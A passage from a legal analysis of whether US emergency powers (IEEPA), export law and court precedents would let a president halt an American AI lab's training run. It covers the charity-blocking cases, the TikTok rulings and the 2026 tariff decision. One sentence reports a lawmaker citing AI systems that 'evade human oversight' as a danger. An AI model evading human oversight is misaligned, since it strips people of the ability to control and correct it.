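The House had tried to address the rental problem more directly on January 12, 2026, when it passed the Remote Access Security Act 369 to 22, according to Crowell & Moring's *House Passes Remote Access Security Act* (2026). Supporters wanted to close a gap in ECRA that let Chinese companies remotely use chips they could not legally import. "You can't buy it, so you shouldn't be able to rent it either," Representative Bill Huizenga said in the debate, recorded in the Congressional Record's *Remote Access Security Act* (2026). Representative Gabe Amo, a Democrat, complained that Trump had dropped Biden's controls on remote access without replacing them.

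The bill would let Commerce require a license when a foreign person uses a controlled item remotely over a network, if the secretary finds that the use could seriously threaten national security or foreign policy. The item would not have to cross a border, so the bill would cover chips in Texas. Representative Michael Baumgartner told the House that the bill concerned users from China, Russia, Iran and North Korea, but its text covers any foreign person. His examples of dangerous uses included training AI systems "that evade human oversight", so the bill's supporters were thinking about more than weapons and hacking.

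The Remote Access Security Act was still a bill in late June 2026, when the advocacy group FDD Action endorsed it in *H.R. 2683 / S. 3519, Remote Access Security Act* (2026). The research group IAPS argues in *Remote Access Security Act (RASA)* that the Senate version defines cloud services too narrowly.

An AI company might argue, as with the COINS Act, that the bill would have been unnecessary if IEEPA already covered the subject. The argument is even weaker here, because the members were discussing a gap in the export statute and did not mention IEEPA.

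### Two customers on the same servers

Suppose an American cloud company rents a cluster in Texas to a Shanghai company for three months and then to an American lab. Each customer trains its own model with 2 × 10²⁶ operations, and the two models are equally good at finding software flaws.

| Measure | Shanghai company's run | American lab's run |
|---|---|---|
| 2024 proposal, under IEEPA | Provider verifies the customer and reports the run; Commerce can close the account over hacking | Provider collects basic customer details |
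| November 2026 chip rule, mainly under ECRA | Apparently no license, because the chips are in Texas | No license |
| Remote Access Security Act, if enacted | Commerce can require a license | No license |

Under IEEPA, the runs differ in whether a foreigner has a property interest. The Shanghai company has a contractual right to use the machines and owns the model they produce. That gives a foreign national an interest in the property, so the president could probably go further than the proposal did and forbid the provider to continue the run. An American company would then have to stop a training run in Texas. The American lab's run uses the same chips and electricity and creates the same danger, but the lab's contract with the cloud company gives no foreigner a comparable interest.

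Under the proposal, the American lab's run would not have been reportable even if the lab had foreign shareholders. If a Canadian investor owned 30% of the lab, the provider would have had to verify the investor's identity, but the lab would still have been a U.S. person. This exclusion may have been a policy choice, like the data rule's treatment of domestic deals, so it only modestly supports the lab. Biden's 2023 order also treated American developers' runs separately from foreign customers' runs, using the Defense Production Act rather than IEEPA to make American developers report their large runs.

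The lab's position would be weaker if it rented the cluster from a Dutch company, which would own the machines. A president who had declared a suitable emergency could then try to forbid their use for the training run. The lab could move to an American-owned data center if it found one with enough free chips.

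## Court tests: blocked American charities, TikTok and WeChat

Courts have examined two groups of IEEPA orders that applied inside the United States. Between 2002 and 2012, they ruled on lawsuits by four American charities whose property the Treasury had frozen because it suspected them of funding terrorists. In 2020, TikTok and groups of app users challenged Trump's attempt to ban TikTok and WeChat in the United States. If the president ordered an American AI lab to stop training, the lab would have to rely on the words "any interest" in IEEPA, and the charity cases are the main authority on those words. The app cases concerned IEEPA's exceptions and the First Amendment.

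### What blocking does to an organization

In September 2001, President George W. Bush declared an emergency over terrorism in Executive Order 13224. The order let the Treasury block the property of anyone who supported listed terrorists or was controlled by them.

In *Al Haramain Islamic Foundation v. United States Department of the Treasury*, Graber (2012) wrote for the Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for the western states, that a block "completely shutters all domestic operations". If the Treasury blocked an AI lab, the lab's bank, landlord and electricity supplier would all need a license to keep dealing with it. A single order would stop training, sales and internal use.

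The government could then license any activities it wanted the company to continue. It gave Global Relief Foundation, one of the four charities, several licenses to pay business expenses and lawyers from its frozen funds. An AI lab might similarly get permission to pay its security staff and keep serving hospitals, but not to train a new model. Blocking is therefore the most complete way to halt a company under IEEPA, if the government can show a foreign interest in the company's property.

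### How the courts found a foreign interest

Global Relief, a charity incorporated in Illinois, worked in about 25 foreign countries and territories, including Afghanistan, Iraq and Syria. On December 14, 2001, the Treasury froze all its assets. The charity argued that IEEPA could not apply to it because it was legally an American citizen and owned everything in its bank accounts, so no foreigner had an interest in them.

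In *Global Relief Foundation, Inc. v. O'Neill*, Easterbrook (2002) accepted much of this argument but ruled for the government. Writing for the appeals court in Chicago, he agreed that foreign directors and shareholders do not change an American corporation's nationality. But he thought IEEPA's reach depended on who benefits from property, not just who legally owns it. If a bank manages a trust, for example, the bank legally owns the money, but the people the trust supports have a beneficial interest in it.

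The judge imagined Osama bin Laden putting his fortune into an Illinois trust run by an American bank, with instructions to make the money available for al Qaeda's weapons. He also imagined al Qaeda setting up a Delaware corporation and transferring its funds there. The legal owner would be American in both cases, but the danger would be the same. The judge concluded that "the focus must be on how assets could be controlled and used". Global Relief worked abroad and spent its money for the benefit of foreigners, so IEEPA covered its property.

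He added that a foreign beneficial interest does not automatically justify a freeze. The Treasury still needed evidence that Global Relief supported terrorism, and he left that question to the trial court. Another judge on the panel, Richard Cudahy, agreed with the result but warned that the idea of an "interest" could be "tenuous" in some cases.

When Global Relief asked the Supreme Court to hear the case, the government relied on foreign control of the charity's assets as well as foreign benefit from them. Two of the charity's three directors were foreign nationals, and the Department of Justice's *Global Relief Fund. v. Snow* brief argued that this majority had a legal right to decide what happened to the assets. The Court declined to take the case.

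The Holy Land Foundation, a Texas organization that described itself as the largest Muslim charity in the country, argued more narrowly that the government could block property only if a foreigner had a legally enforceable interest in it. In *Holy Land Foundation for Relief and Development v. Ashcroft*, Sentelle (2003) rejected this argument for the appeals court in Washington, D.C. He reasoned that the words "any interest" set no limit, and that Congress had let the Treasury define the term, which the Treasury had done as broadly as possible. The court found that Hamas, the Palestinian group, had an interest in the foundation's property, based on evidence that the foundation raised money for Hamas in the United States and had received funds from Hamas officials. It therefore upheld the freeze on all the foundation's assets.

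Sentelle also cited an earlier ruling that courts should defer to the Treasury's definition. That support is weaker since *Loper Bright*, but he relied first on the statute's text, so his conclusion probably still holds. Courts can still reject the Treasury's reading of other words in IEEPA. In *Van Loon v. Department of the Treasury* (2024), the appeals court in New Orleans held that the Treasury could not block certain self-running programs on a cryptocurrency network, because nobody could own or change them, so they were not "property". An AI lab could not easily make that argument, since it owns its chips and controls its model's weights.

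KindHearts, an Ohio charity, started work in 2002 after the government shut down Global Relief and Holy Land. In February 2006 the Treasury froze its property, including about $1 million in bank accounts, while it investigated possible links to Hamas. In *KindHearts for Charitable Humanitarian Development, Inc. v. Geithner* (2009), Judge James Carr of the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of Ohio found a foreign interest in the property solely because the charity's president was a foreign national. He did not ask whether the charity's president stood to gain anything from the money. He also held that the interest need not belong to a country under sanctions or to one of its citizens.

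The fourth charity, the Al Haramain Islamic Foundation of Oregon, ran a prayer house in Ashland and did most of its work in the state. It shared founders with a large Saudi charity of the same name. The Treasury froze the Oregon foundation's property in February 2004 and listed it as a supporter of terrorism that September. The Treasury put the frozen amount at about $20,310, but the charity said this left out $440,000 from the sale of its Ashland property.

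The trial court in Oregon had found a foreign interest because Al Haramain's president and treasurer were foreigners, according to the KindHearts ruling. On appeal, Graber found that the Treasury had enough evidence to list the charity, because it operated as a branch of the Saudi network and because Soliman Al-Buthe, a Saudi whom the Treasury had listed as a terrorist, sat on its board. One listed director was enough to show control. Al Haramain kept Al-Buthe on its board for years, but an AI lab in that position could presumably remove the director.

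### Whether an AI lab's foreign ties would be enough

The charity rulings establish that an American charter does not protect an organization from IEEPA, but not that every foreign connection is enough to subject an organization to the law. In his survey of the cases up to 2009, Judge Carr found that courts had considered this question for American corporations only when foreigners held senior posts or board seats, or when the Treasury had already listed the corporation for channeling money to foreign terrorists. None of the four charities had shareholders.

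Suppose an American-founded AI lab has an all-American board. Foreign funds own 15% of it with no special rights, a Japanese bank has lent it $2 billion secured on its chips, and a fifth of its revenue comes from customers abroad.

Under the literal definition, the foreign funds have an interest in the lab's property. A shareholder gains when the company's property earns money, and it is hard to deny that this is an "indirect" interest "of any nature whatsoever". But Easterbrook asked how foreigners could control and use the assets. The funds cannot tell the lab what to train or take its weights, and they receive at most 15% of what it distributes to shareholders, so they look very different from al Qaeda operating through a Delaware company.

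The Treasury's sanctions regulations also give the lab some support. They treat a blocked person who owns at least half of a company as having an interest in all of its property, but a smaller stake does not automatically block that property. This rule would be odd if every share gave its owner an interest in everything the company had. The government could reply that the 50% line only decides when blocking is automatic, and that the Treasury has never promised to ignore smaller stakes.

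A court would probably side with the lab on whether its foreign shareholders bring it under IEEPA. The charity rulings contain broad language, but the judges used it in cases where foreigners ran the organization or the organization allegedly served a foreign enemy. Most large American companies have foreign shareholders, so a court might require clearer words from Congress before applying that language to a passive 15% stake. The major questions doctrine requires such clarity for highly consequential powers.

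The Japanese bank may be a better link for the government, though it has no share in the lab. A lender with security over the chips has a recognized legal interest in them and could seize them if the lab stopped paying. That interest would probably satisfy Holy Land's narrow test. The president could then argue that IEEPA lets him forbid the "use" of the chips for training, even though a Japanese bank poses no threat. An unsecured loan would be a weaker link, because the bank would have only a claim to repayment.

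If the order only banned training on chips that secured a foreign loan, the lab could borrow from an American bank, repay the Japanese one and keep training. If the government blocked the chips instead, the lab might need a license to make the repayment. Labs that borrow heavily from abroad to build data centers may therefore be more exposed to IEEPA than labs that sell shares to foreigners.

Foreign customers have an interest in their contracts with the lab, in any prepaid credit and perhaps in a version of the model that the lab adapted for them, but ordinarily not in the underlying weights. The appeals court in Denver took a similar view of payments in *Centrifugal Casting Machine Co. v. American Bank & Trust* (1992). An American manufacturer had received a down payment on a sale to Iraq through a bank's letter of credit, and the court rejected the government's claim that Iraq still had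 an interest in the money.

The government might argue that a lab with foreign customers uses its model for the benefit of foreigners, just as Global Relief used its money. But Global Relief gave its money away, while the lab sells a service and keeps the proceeds. Easterbrook drew a related distinction to explain *Dames & Moore*, in which the Supreme Court had remarked that Americans' legal claims against Iran were not in themselves Iranian property. He noted that those claims were meant to produce money for use in the United States, and an American lab could argue that its model is too.

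The KindHearts ruling is the greatest threat to the lab on this question. If a foreigner who runs an organization has an interest in its property, IEEPA could cover an American lab with a Canadian chief executive, even one who had a green card and owned no shares. Many AI companies employ foreigners in senior positions. But the ruling came from a single trial judge, who spent two sentences on the point and did not explain how running an organization gives someone an interest in its property. Other courts do not have to follow it, and they could limit it to executives who control the assets. The lab could also appoint an American chief executive.

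### Notice, secret evidence and warrants

An organization that loses an argument over the meaning of "interest" can still challenge how the government acted. The charities had more success with these challenges, but mostly too late to save the organizations.

None of the charities had a right to a hearing before the freeze. Easterbrook reasoned that a warning would let an enemy move the money abroad, and that the owner could seek compensation if the freeze turned out to be illegal. This reasoning is weaker for AI chips than for bank accounts, since nobody can move a data center overnight. But a lab could quickly copy its model weights to a foreign server, so the government would have a similar reason not to warn it.

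He also rejected the comparison with President Harry Truman's seizure of the steel mills in 1952, which the Supreme Court had struck down. Truman had acted without a statute, while Bush was using powers Congress had granted. A president who ordered a lab with no foreign interest in its property to stop training AI models would be much closer to Truman's position.

After the government freezes an organization's assets, the organization has a right to know roughly why. Holy Land had 31 days to answer new evidence before the Treasury listed it a second time, and Judge Sentelle thought that was enough. He let the Treasury rely on hearsay and classified documents that only the judges could read, and held that the charity had no right to cross-examine witnesses. An AI lab accused of letting a foreign government steal its model could face the same kind of case, and might never learn which employee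 or server the government suspected.

KindHearts and Al Haramain got much worse treatment. The Treasury took 15 months to tell KindHearts of its provisional decision to list the charity. It also misplaced a submission from KindHearts with 1,369 pages of evidence attached. Over four years, the only document Al Haramain received that gave any reasons was a press release covering one of the three grounds the Treasury finally relied on. The courts held that the Treasury had denied both charities due process, the constitutional right to fair procedures.

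Graber held that the Treasury must give an American organization a timely statement of reasons, unless national security prevents it. The Treasury must also consider measures such as providing an unclassified summary of secret evidence or letting a lawyer with a security clearance read the documents. But these requirements did not help Al Haramain, because Graber was confident that the Treasury would have listed it anyway. She acknowledged that the public evidence was not overwhelming and described her review as "extremely deferential".

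The most important victories came under the Fourth Amendment, which restricts searches and seizures. The government argued that a freeze was not a seizure because it did not take ownership of the property. The U.S. District Court for the Northern District of Ohio disagreed, since the law treats holding a traveler's luggage for 90 minutes as a seizure and KindHearts had lost the use of everything it owned. The court said the Treasury should therefore have obtained a warrant based on probable cause, including probable cause to believe that a foreign national had an interest in the property. That requirement would help an AI lab, because the government would have to show a judge the foreign link before freezing the lab's property.

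The Ninth Circuit also required a warrant in the Al Haramain case. The government said warrants would be impractical, but Graber pointed out that the Treasury listed few organizations in the United States. She was troubled that the Treasury could freeze anyone's property, whereas earlier exceptions to the warrant rule covered limited groups such as people on probation. In an emergency, the Treasury could freeze property first and get the warrant afterwards.

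When the government asked for a rehearing, the court added a footnote limiting the ruling to the Treasury's first decision to list an American organization. The footnote left open cases where the president names the organization in an executive order, so a president who wanted to avoid a warrant could name the AI lab himself. The government chose not to take the case to the Supreme Court, according to the Charity & Security Network, an advocacy group. Trial judges in Washington, D.C. had already held that a freeze is not a seizure, so whether the government needs a warrant may depend on where the lab sues.

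An order that only bans training might not need a warrant anywhere. The lab would keep its chips and could use them for other work, and courts do not usually treat a ban on one use of property as a seizure. The lab would have a better argument for requiring a warrant if the government made it switch its machines off.

The charities also had trouble paying for their defense. Three blocked charities, including Global Relief and Holy Land, had spent more than $3 million of their frozen money on lawyers, which drew criticism from Congress. The Treasury then refused for over two years to let KindHearts pay its lawyers from its own funds. In March 2009 it released $27,040 of the $46,000 they had requested. A blocked AI lab with billions of dollars in the bank could likewise need the government's permission to spend its own money on a lawsuit against the government.

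KindHearts won most of its constitutional arguments but never reopened. Under a settlement in May 2012, more than six years after the freeze, it could pay its debts and give what remained to approved charities before dissolving, according to the Charity & Security Network. The Treasury agreed to take it off the terrorism list and pay its legal fees. An AI lab would fall behind its competitors long before it won a six-year case, so it would need an injunction within weeks.

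### The 2020 orders against TikTok and WeChat

TikTok's owner and WeChat's users did get injunctions within weeks. On August 6, 2020, Trump issued orders against the two apps, relying on the supply-chain emergency he had declared in Executive Order 13873. Starting in 45 days, the orders would bar transactions with ByteDance, TikTok's Chinese owner, and transactions related to WeChat with Tencent, that app's Chinese owner. The commerce secretary would decide which transactions the bans covered.

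On September 18 the Commerce Department published its lists of banned transactions. The rules would bar American app stores from offering or updating the apps, and American companies from hosting them, speeding up their delivery or carrying their traffic under special contracts. They would also bar anyone from building the apps' code into other software in the United States. For WeChat, the department also banned payments made through the app. The WeChat bans were due to start on September 20. For TikTok, the app store ban would come first, and the remaining bans would follow on November 12.

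Commerce cut off the American businesses that kept the apps running, so the apps would gradually stop working. It did not order users to delete anything. A government could try to halt an AI company in the same way, through orders to cloud providers and app stores, but it would still need to find a foreign interest in the property. That was easy in 2020 because Chinese companies owned the apps, so these cases do little to clarify what "any interest" means.

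Three courts stopped the bans with preliminary injunctions, which keep things as they are while a lawsuit continues.

| Case | Court and date | Main ground | What the court stopped |
|---|---|---|---|
| *U.S. WeChat Users Alliance v. Trump* | Northern District of California, September 19, 2020 | First Amendment | The WeChat bans |
| *TikTok v. Trump* | District of Columbia, September 27 and December 7, 2020 | IEEPA's exceptions for informational materials and personal communications | The app-store ban, then the other TikTok bans |
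| *Marland v. Trump* | Eastern District of Pennsylvania, October 30, 2020 | IEEPA's exception for informational materials | The TikTok bans |

### The constitutional ruling on WeChat

American users, not Tencent, brought the WeChat case. Many were Chinese speakers who used the app to reach relatives in China, where the government blocks most alternatives. Judge Laurel Beeler found that they had raised serious questions under the First Amendment, because the bans would cut off their main means of communication.

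The government said its purpose was to protect national security, not to control what people wrote. Beeler thought the bans were probably too broad even under the more lenient test for rules that do not target particular ideas. The government had considerable evidence about the general threat from China but little about WeChat itself. It could also have tried narrower measures, such as banning the app from government devices. In October an appeals court refused to suspend the injunction.

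Users of an American chatbot could bring a similar lawsuit if the government took it offline. They would have a weaker case if they could switch to a competing chatbot, since the WeChat users won largely because they had no good substitute. An order that only stopped a company from training its next model would be even harder for users to challenge on this ground, because it would not cut off a service they already had.

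### The statutory rulings on TikTok

In the TikTok case, Judge Carl Nichols based his injunction on IEEPA and did not decide the First Amendment question. IEEPA bars the president from regulating informational materials "directly or indirectly". The government argued that it was regulating business deals between companies, not the videos people shared. But Nichols reasoned that the bans were meant to stop Americans from using TikTok, which would stop them from exchanging films, photographs and news with people abroad.

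Nichols also applied the exception for personal communications, which covers only those that transfer nothing of value. The government pointed out that users' messages have commercial value to TikTok. He answered that the same is true of almost any modern platform, so the government's reading would leave very little of the exception. In December he added that Commerce had probably acted arbitrarily by failing to consider an obvious alternative to a complete ban.

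Douglas Marland and two other TikTok creators brought the Pennsylvania case. Judge Wendy Beetlestone compared their short videos to the films, artworks and photographs that IEEPA lists, and found that Commerce had probably exceeded its authority. Like Nichols, she relied on the word "indirectly" to reject the argument that Commerce was only regulating business services.

These rulings would help an AI company resist an order that cut off its foreign users, because the government could not avoid the exception by directing the order at hosting companies instead. But the judges were protecting videos and messages that people made and shared, and they did not have to decide whether a chatbot's answers or the software behind a service also qualify. The rulings also do little to protect a training run, since the exception covers only imports and exports.

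These rulings are also early decisions by trial judges, who found only that the challengers were likely to win. Biden revoked both orders in June 2021, and the appeals ended before any higher court decided whether Nichols and Beetlestone had read the exceptions correctly.

### The 2024 divest-or-ban statute

Congress tried a different method in April 2024 with the Protecting Americans from Foreign Adversary Controlled Applications Act. The act makes it illegal for American app stores and hosting companies to distribute, maintain or update an app that a foreign adversary controls. It named TikTok and gave ByteDance 270 days, until January 19, 2025, to sell the American business. The president can add other large apps after giving public notice and reporting to Congress.

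The act applies to a company if people or companies from an adversary country own at least 20% of it, or if it is subject to their direction or control. Congress thus answered the shareholder question that IEEPA leaves open, but only for adversary countries. A Canadian pension fund's stake would not count, however large. Penalties can reach $5,000 for each American user, so an app store could theoretically owe $850 billion for TikTok's 170 million users.

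The act targets many of the same American businesses as the 2020 orders, but the arguments that defeated those orders in the TikTok cases no longer worked, because IEEPA's exceptions limit what a president may do under IEEPA and do not restrict new laws passed by Congress. TikTok therefore had to argue that the act was unconstitutional.

The Supreme Court unanimously upheld the act on January 17, 2025, in *TikTok v. Garland*. The justices assumed that the First Amendment applied but used the more lenient test, because Congress wanted to keep China from collecting data on tens of millions of Americans, a reason unrelated to what people said on the app. The Court accepted a forced sale as a reasonable way to prevent that. It stressed that its decision was narrow and depended on TikTok's size and China's potential control over it.

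An AI company could cite the act as evidence that IEEPA was not enough. This argument is stronger than it was for the COINS Act, because courts had stopped the president from using IEEPA against TikTok. But the courts relied on IEEPA's exceptions, so the act is weak evidence of whether a slight foreign interest brings an American company under IEEPA.

Congress could halt AI development much more directly than a president using IEEPA. A statute could limit training by American companies without a declared emergency or a foreign interest in anyone's property. The TikTok decision would help the government defend such a law if its purpose had nothing to do with what the models write. But the decision would not settle the case, because the justices relied heavily on foreign control of TikTok, and an American-owned lab is not under foreign control.

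Even a valid statute depends on the president to enforce it. On January 20, 2025, one day after the TikTok act's deadline, Trump told the Justice Department not to enforce it for 75 days, and he extended that period several times. He approved a sale in September 2025. The deal closed in January 2026 and left ByteDance with just under 20% of the new American company.

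## The Supreme Court's 2026 tariff ruling

In 2025 Trump became the first president to use IEEPA to impose tariffs. On February 20, 2026, the Supreme Court held by six votes to three in *Learning Resources, Inc. v. Trump* that the act does not authorize them. The case concerned a tax rather than a ban, but the justices had to decide what kinds of action IEEPA's verbs cover, so both sides in a dispute over an AI halt would cite it.

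Trump had declared emergencies over illegal drugs and trade deficits. He set duties of 25% on most Canadian and Mexican goods and at least 10% on goods from every trading partner. At one point, most Chinese goods faced duties of 145%. Small businesses and 12 states sued. The government conceded that a president has no inherent power to impose tariffs in peacetime, so its whole case depended on the power IEEPA gives the president to "regulate" imports.

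The challengers first won on May 28, 2025, in the Court of International Trade, but the tariffs stayed in force for almost nine more months while the government appealed. Importers may get refunds, but an AI lab that won on the same timetable could not recover the lost months of training.

### What six justices agreed on

Seven justices wrote opinions. Only the parts of Chief Justice John Roberts's opinion that six justices joined are binding, as the Congressional Research Service's *Supreme Court Rules Against Tariffs Imposed Under the International Emergency Economic Powers* (2026) explains.

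| Point | Justices who accepted it | Binding? |
|---|---|---|
| "Regulate" in IEEPA does not include taxing | Roberts, Sotomayor, Kagan, Gorsuch, Barrett, Jackson | Yes |
| The lack of any earlier IEEPA tariff is strong evidence against the power | The same six | Yes |
| The president needs clear authorization from Congress for a power this large, even in an emergency | Roberts, Gorsuch, Barrett | No |
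| The major questions doctrine does not apply in foreign affairs | Kavanaugh, Thomas, Alito | No |

IEEPA never mentions tariffs or duties, and Roberts thought Congress would have named such an important power if it had meant to grant it. The government could not find any other federal law in which "regulate" includes taxing. For example, the Securities and Exchange Commission may regulate trading in shares, but the government admitted that it may not tax it. IEEPA also uses "regulate" for exports, which the Constitution forbids the government to tax.

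The government argued that a president who can prohibit imports must also be able to tax them, because a tariff is milder than a ban. Roberts answered that tariffs differ in kind from IEEPA's other powers because they raise revenue. Justice Brett Kavanaugh, dissenting, found it odd that, as he read the ruling, a president could block every import from China but could not charge even a $1 tariff on them.

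Under the ruling, a president might be able to use IEEPA to ban imports of advanced chips from Taiwan, but not to put a 25% duty on them. The president probably also could not charge developers a fee for each large training run if the fee was meant to raise money. An order to stop a training run raises no money, so the main reason the tariffs failed does not apply to it. The government would rely on the statute's word "prohibit" and would not have to read "regulate" broadly.

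### The nine verbs and "domestic actors"

Roberts also read IEEPA's nine verbs together and concluded that taxing did not belong among them. He wrote that each authorizes a distinct action in "sanctioning foreign actors or controlling domestic actors engaged in foreign commerce". As examples, he cited a 2001 order blocking imports of diamonds from rebels in Sierra Leone and a 1995 order prohibiting transactions with people who threatened the Middle East peace process.

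In this passage, six justices confirm that a president can use IEEPA to control Americans' own conduct, not only to freeze foreigners' assets. That helps the government defend its technology rules, because each rule now in force controls Americans who are dealing with something foreign. A reseller of Kaspersky's software was handling a Russian product, and a fund that buys shares in a Shanghai AI company is acquiring Chinese property.

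A lower court would take Roberts's reference to domestic actors engaged in foreign commerce seriously but would not have to treat it as a new source of power. A government lawyer might argue that it covers an American lab with customers in France, so perhaps the president may control everything the lab does, including training. But Roberts was describing the people IEEPA reaches, and the statute separately limits which property it reaches. Both of his examples involve foreign dealings. He needed the sentence only to explain why taxing did not fit, and he added that the Court was not trying to define the full extent of the power to regulate imports.

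The lab could quote the same words. If IEEPA is a law for controlling Americans engaged in foreign commerce, it is hard to apply to a lab that sells only to Americans and whose only foreign connection is some passive shareholders.

Justice Elena Kagan, writing for the three liberal justices, counted nine verbs in IEEPA and 11 objects, such as "acquisition", "transfer" and "use", which combine into 99 possible actions. Regulating imports is one of them, and none of the other 98 raises revenue. Prohibiting the use of property is also among the 99, so a lab could not seriously argue that IEEPA contains no power to stop someone using a machine. But Kagan described all these actions as controls on foreign commerce and summed up the act as giving the president authority over transactions involving foreign property, so the lab could still argue that the machine is not foreign property in any sense.

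### The major questions doctrine

Roberts also relied on the major questions doctrine, but only Justices Neil Gorsuch and Amy Coney Barrett joined that part of his opinion. The doctrine requires clear congressional authorization, and the Court had already used it to stop Biden from cancelling $430 billion in student loans and from imposing a vaccine mandate on 84 million Americans. The tariffs were even bigger, as the government itself cited projections that they would reduce the deficit by $4 trillion.

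The government asked for an exception for emergency statutes, arguing that Congress writes them broadly to deal with events it cannot foresee. Roberts refused, quoting Justice Robert Jackson's 1952 warning that emergency powers "tend to kindle emergencies" and worrying that Congress could end an emergency only with a veto-proof majority. Kavanaugh replied that either chamber can refuse to fund a measure it dislikes. His point is fair for a tariff that lasts for years, but Congress votes on most spending once a year, and a halted lab could lose its lead in a few months.

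Roberts was more cautious about a foreign affairs exception to the major questions doctrine. He refused one for tariffs because the Constitution gives that power to Congress alone, but he left open whether one might apply to "other powers that implicate foreign affairs". The government would argue that an AI halt falls under those other powers. It would also point out that Roberts thought the doctrine applied with particular force to taxing, which a halt does not involve.

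An order to stop all frontier training in the United States would surely be consequential enough for the major questions doctrine to apply, but a short order to one lab might not be. If the doctrine applied, a court would ask whether Congress had clearly authorized the order. "Prohibit" and "use" are clear, so the argument would be about "any interest". The government would say that no word could be clearer than "any". But Roberts observed that the statutes in earlier major questions cases could also have been read to cover what the government wanted, and the Court still ruled against it after looking at the context. Here the government would be claiming power over an American industry because a few shareholders are foreign, which is a very small basis for that power.

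Gorsuch and Barrett disagreed about why the major questions doctrine exists. In *Article I and the Major Questions Doctrine After Learning Resources*, Del Terzo (2026) suggests a test based on Gorsuch's view, which is whether the president has any constitutional power of his own to take an action that the statute does not authorize. The president had no such power to impose tariffs. Barrett treats the doctrine as part of reading a statute in context, which makes her vote harder to predict.

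Del Terzo thinks that under Gorsuch's test the president has little independent power over civilian technology but may have some over military technology. A president who wanted to stop a training run would therefore describe the model as a weapon. That description would be more convincing for a model that could break into military networks than for one used mainly to write marketing copy. The government would still have to distinguish its case from the 1952 steel mills case, which President Truman lost even though American troops fighting in Korea needed steel.

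Del Terzo also considers the outbound investment rule vulnerable, because Biden used IEEPA in a new way and the president has no power of his own over where Americans invest. Before the ruling, Smith and Toussaint (2026) warned in *Tariffs and sanctions* that many of the arguments against the tariffs could in theory extend to sanctions and investment limits. The danger to the investment rule looks small, since it controls dealings in plainly foreign property and Congress has now given the program its own statute. Six justices also based their decision on the difference between taxing and IEEPA's other powers, so the ruling leaves ordinary bans alone.

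### How the other justices might view a ban on training

A lab could not count on the three liberal justices to oppose a halt just because they opposed the tariffs. Gorsuch complained that they had read other broad statutes very generously, including the workplace safety law behind the vaccine mandate and the law used to regulate power plants. A president who presented a halt as a safety measure might hope for a similarly generous reading. Kagan answered that Congress delegates power in different ways, so the same method of reading will sometimes favor the government and sometimes not.

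One of her arguments against the tariffs would do little to help a lab. Congress has passed several tariff laws that limit rates, duration and procedure, and a president who could impose any tariff under IEEPA would have no reason to follow those limits. Congress does not appear to have passed comparable laws giving the president limited powers to stop AI training, so a lab would have little basis for arguing that a broad reading of IEEPA would make such limits pointless.

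The legislative history is more useful. Justice Ketanji Brown Jackson wrote separately that committee reports are among the best evidence of what Congress wanted. She quoted the Senate committee's description of this part of IEEPA as a power to control or freeze property transactions "where a foreign interest is involved". She also relied on the House report, which says the act would not cover purely domestic transactions, so she would probably give that statement considerable weight. Kagan cited both reports in a footnote as further support. Roberts, writing for the majority, quoted the House committee's complaint that presidents had turned the 1917 act into something Congress never intended, but he did not rest the decision on it.

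The three dissenters seem the most likely to side with the government. Kavanaugh, joined by Justices Clarence Thomas and Samuel Alito, thought courts should read foreign affairs statutes as written and not use the major questions doctrine against the president. He accepted that a president can use IEEPA to impose quotas and complete embargoes. But he too described the act as a power over "international economic transactions". The government would first have to persuade him that a company training a model in Texas for its own use was a matter of foreign affairs.

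Thomas could be even harder to persuade. He wrote that Congress may give the president broad power over foreign trade, because the founding generation regarded such trade as a privilege. However, he thinks Congress may never, even explicitly, hand over the power to make rules that take away people's liberty or property at home, and he includes rules on trade between American states. A ban on a Texas lab using its own chips looks much more like a rule about domestic property than one about foreign trade. Thomas has the broadest view of the president's trade powers of any justice, but he might still vote for the lab if the foreign link was slight.

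### Half a century of practice

One of the challengers' best arguments came from presidential practice. Kagan pointed out that IEEPA was available to eight presidents between 1977 and 2024, and none used it to impose a tariff. When they wanted duties on car tires or washing machines, they used trade laws with stricter conditions. Six justices treated this history as "strong evidence" that IEEPA does not authorize tariffs.

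Presidents have used IEEPA to ban transactions since the Iran hostage crisis. Chief Justice Roberts cited this history to explain what the statute's nine verbs mean, so long practice now supports bans, just as its absence hurt the tariffs. The sanctions programs are therefore fairly safe. The technology rules are newer, but they mostly apply the same kind of ban to new products.

Whether past practice supports an AI halt depends on how broadly one describes the power presidents have used. They have prohibited transactions under IEEPA for over four decades, but none appears to have used it to stop an American company from developing its own product with its own equipment. The government could cite the blocked American charities, but their foreign ties were too strong for them to count as ordinary domestic businesses.

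The narrower description seems more accurate. The justices asked whether any president had claimed the power to impose tariffs under IEEPA, and they did not uphold the tariffs just because presidents had always restricted imports in some way. A lab could reasonably ask whether any president had claimed the power to halt a training run under IEEPA.

Still, the lack of precedent should count for less against an AI halt than it did against the tariffs. Every president since 1977 has had trade disputes and could have used a quick way to impose duties, so the fact that none used IEEPA to do so before 2025 suggests that the law didn't allow it. No president before the 2020s had to deal with frontier AI models. The lab would reply that presidents have had plenty of other reasons to want control over American industries, and that they turned to other laws for it.

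The government might also cite a precedent from before 1977, Franklin Roosevelt's closure of the banks. The majority's treatment of Richard Nixon's tariffs suggests this would not help much. Nixon put a 10% surcharge on many imports in 1971 and kept it for less than five months. His lawyers later defended it under the 1917 act, and a specialized appeals court agreed. The government argued in 2025 that Congress had adopted that reading when it copied the same words into IEEPA. Roberts answered that a single limited decision by such a court was not enough to settle what the words meant. The bank closure is an even weaker precedent because Congress narrowed the clause on banks in 1977.

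A president also could not easily rely on IEEPA's general spirit. In *Dames & Moore*, the Court had let the president suspend Americans' legal claims against Iran even though IEEPA's text did not authorize it, partly because the statute showed that Congress accepted broad presidential action in such crises. Roberts called that case "exceedingly narrow" and said that, if anything, it showed how closely courts should read IEEPA's words.

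### The ruling applied to a training run

Suppose a president orders a Texas lab to stop training its next model for six months because a foreign government is trying to steal the model. In one version, the lab rents its computers from a Dutch company. In another, the lab owns its computers, and its only foreign connection is a group of passive shareholders who own 15% of the lab.

The order is a prohibition in both versions, so the majority's reasoning about taxes does not help the lab. If the computers are Dutch-owned, the order also fits the text well, because the president is prohibiting the use of a foreign national's property. The order would be new, but a court could see it as a new use of a familiar power, much like the ban on Kaspersky's software, and the government would have a good chance of winning.

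If the lab owns the computers, it would probably win, because the government would need both an unusually broad reading of "any interest" and an unprecedented use of the act. The three justices who relied on the major questions doctrine would probably want clearer words from Congress. Jackson could rule against the government based on the 1977 reports, and Thomas could do so based on his constitutional objection. An order that covered every frontier developer and had no time limit would be even easier to challenge, because Roberts objected to tariffs of unlimited amount, duration and scope.

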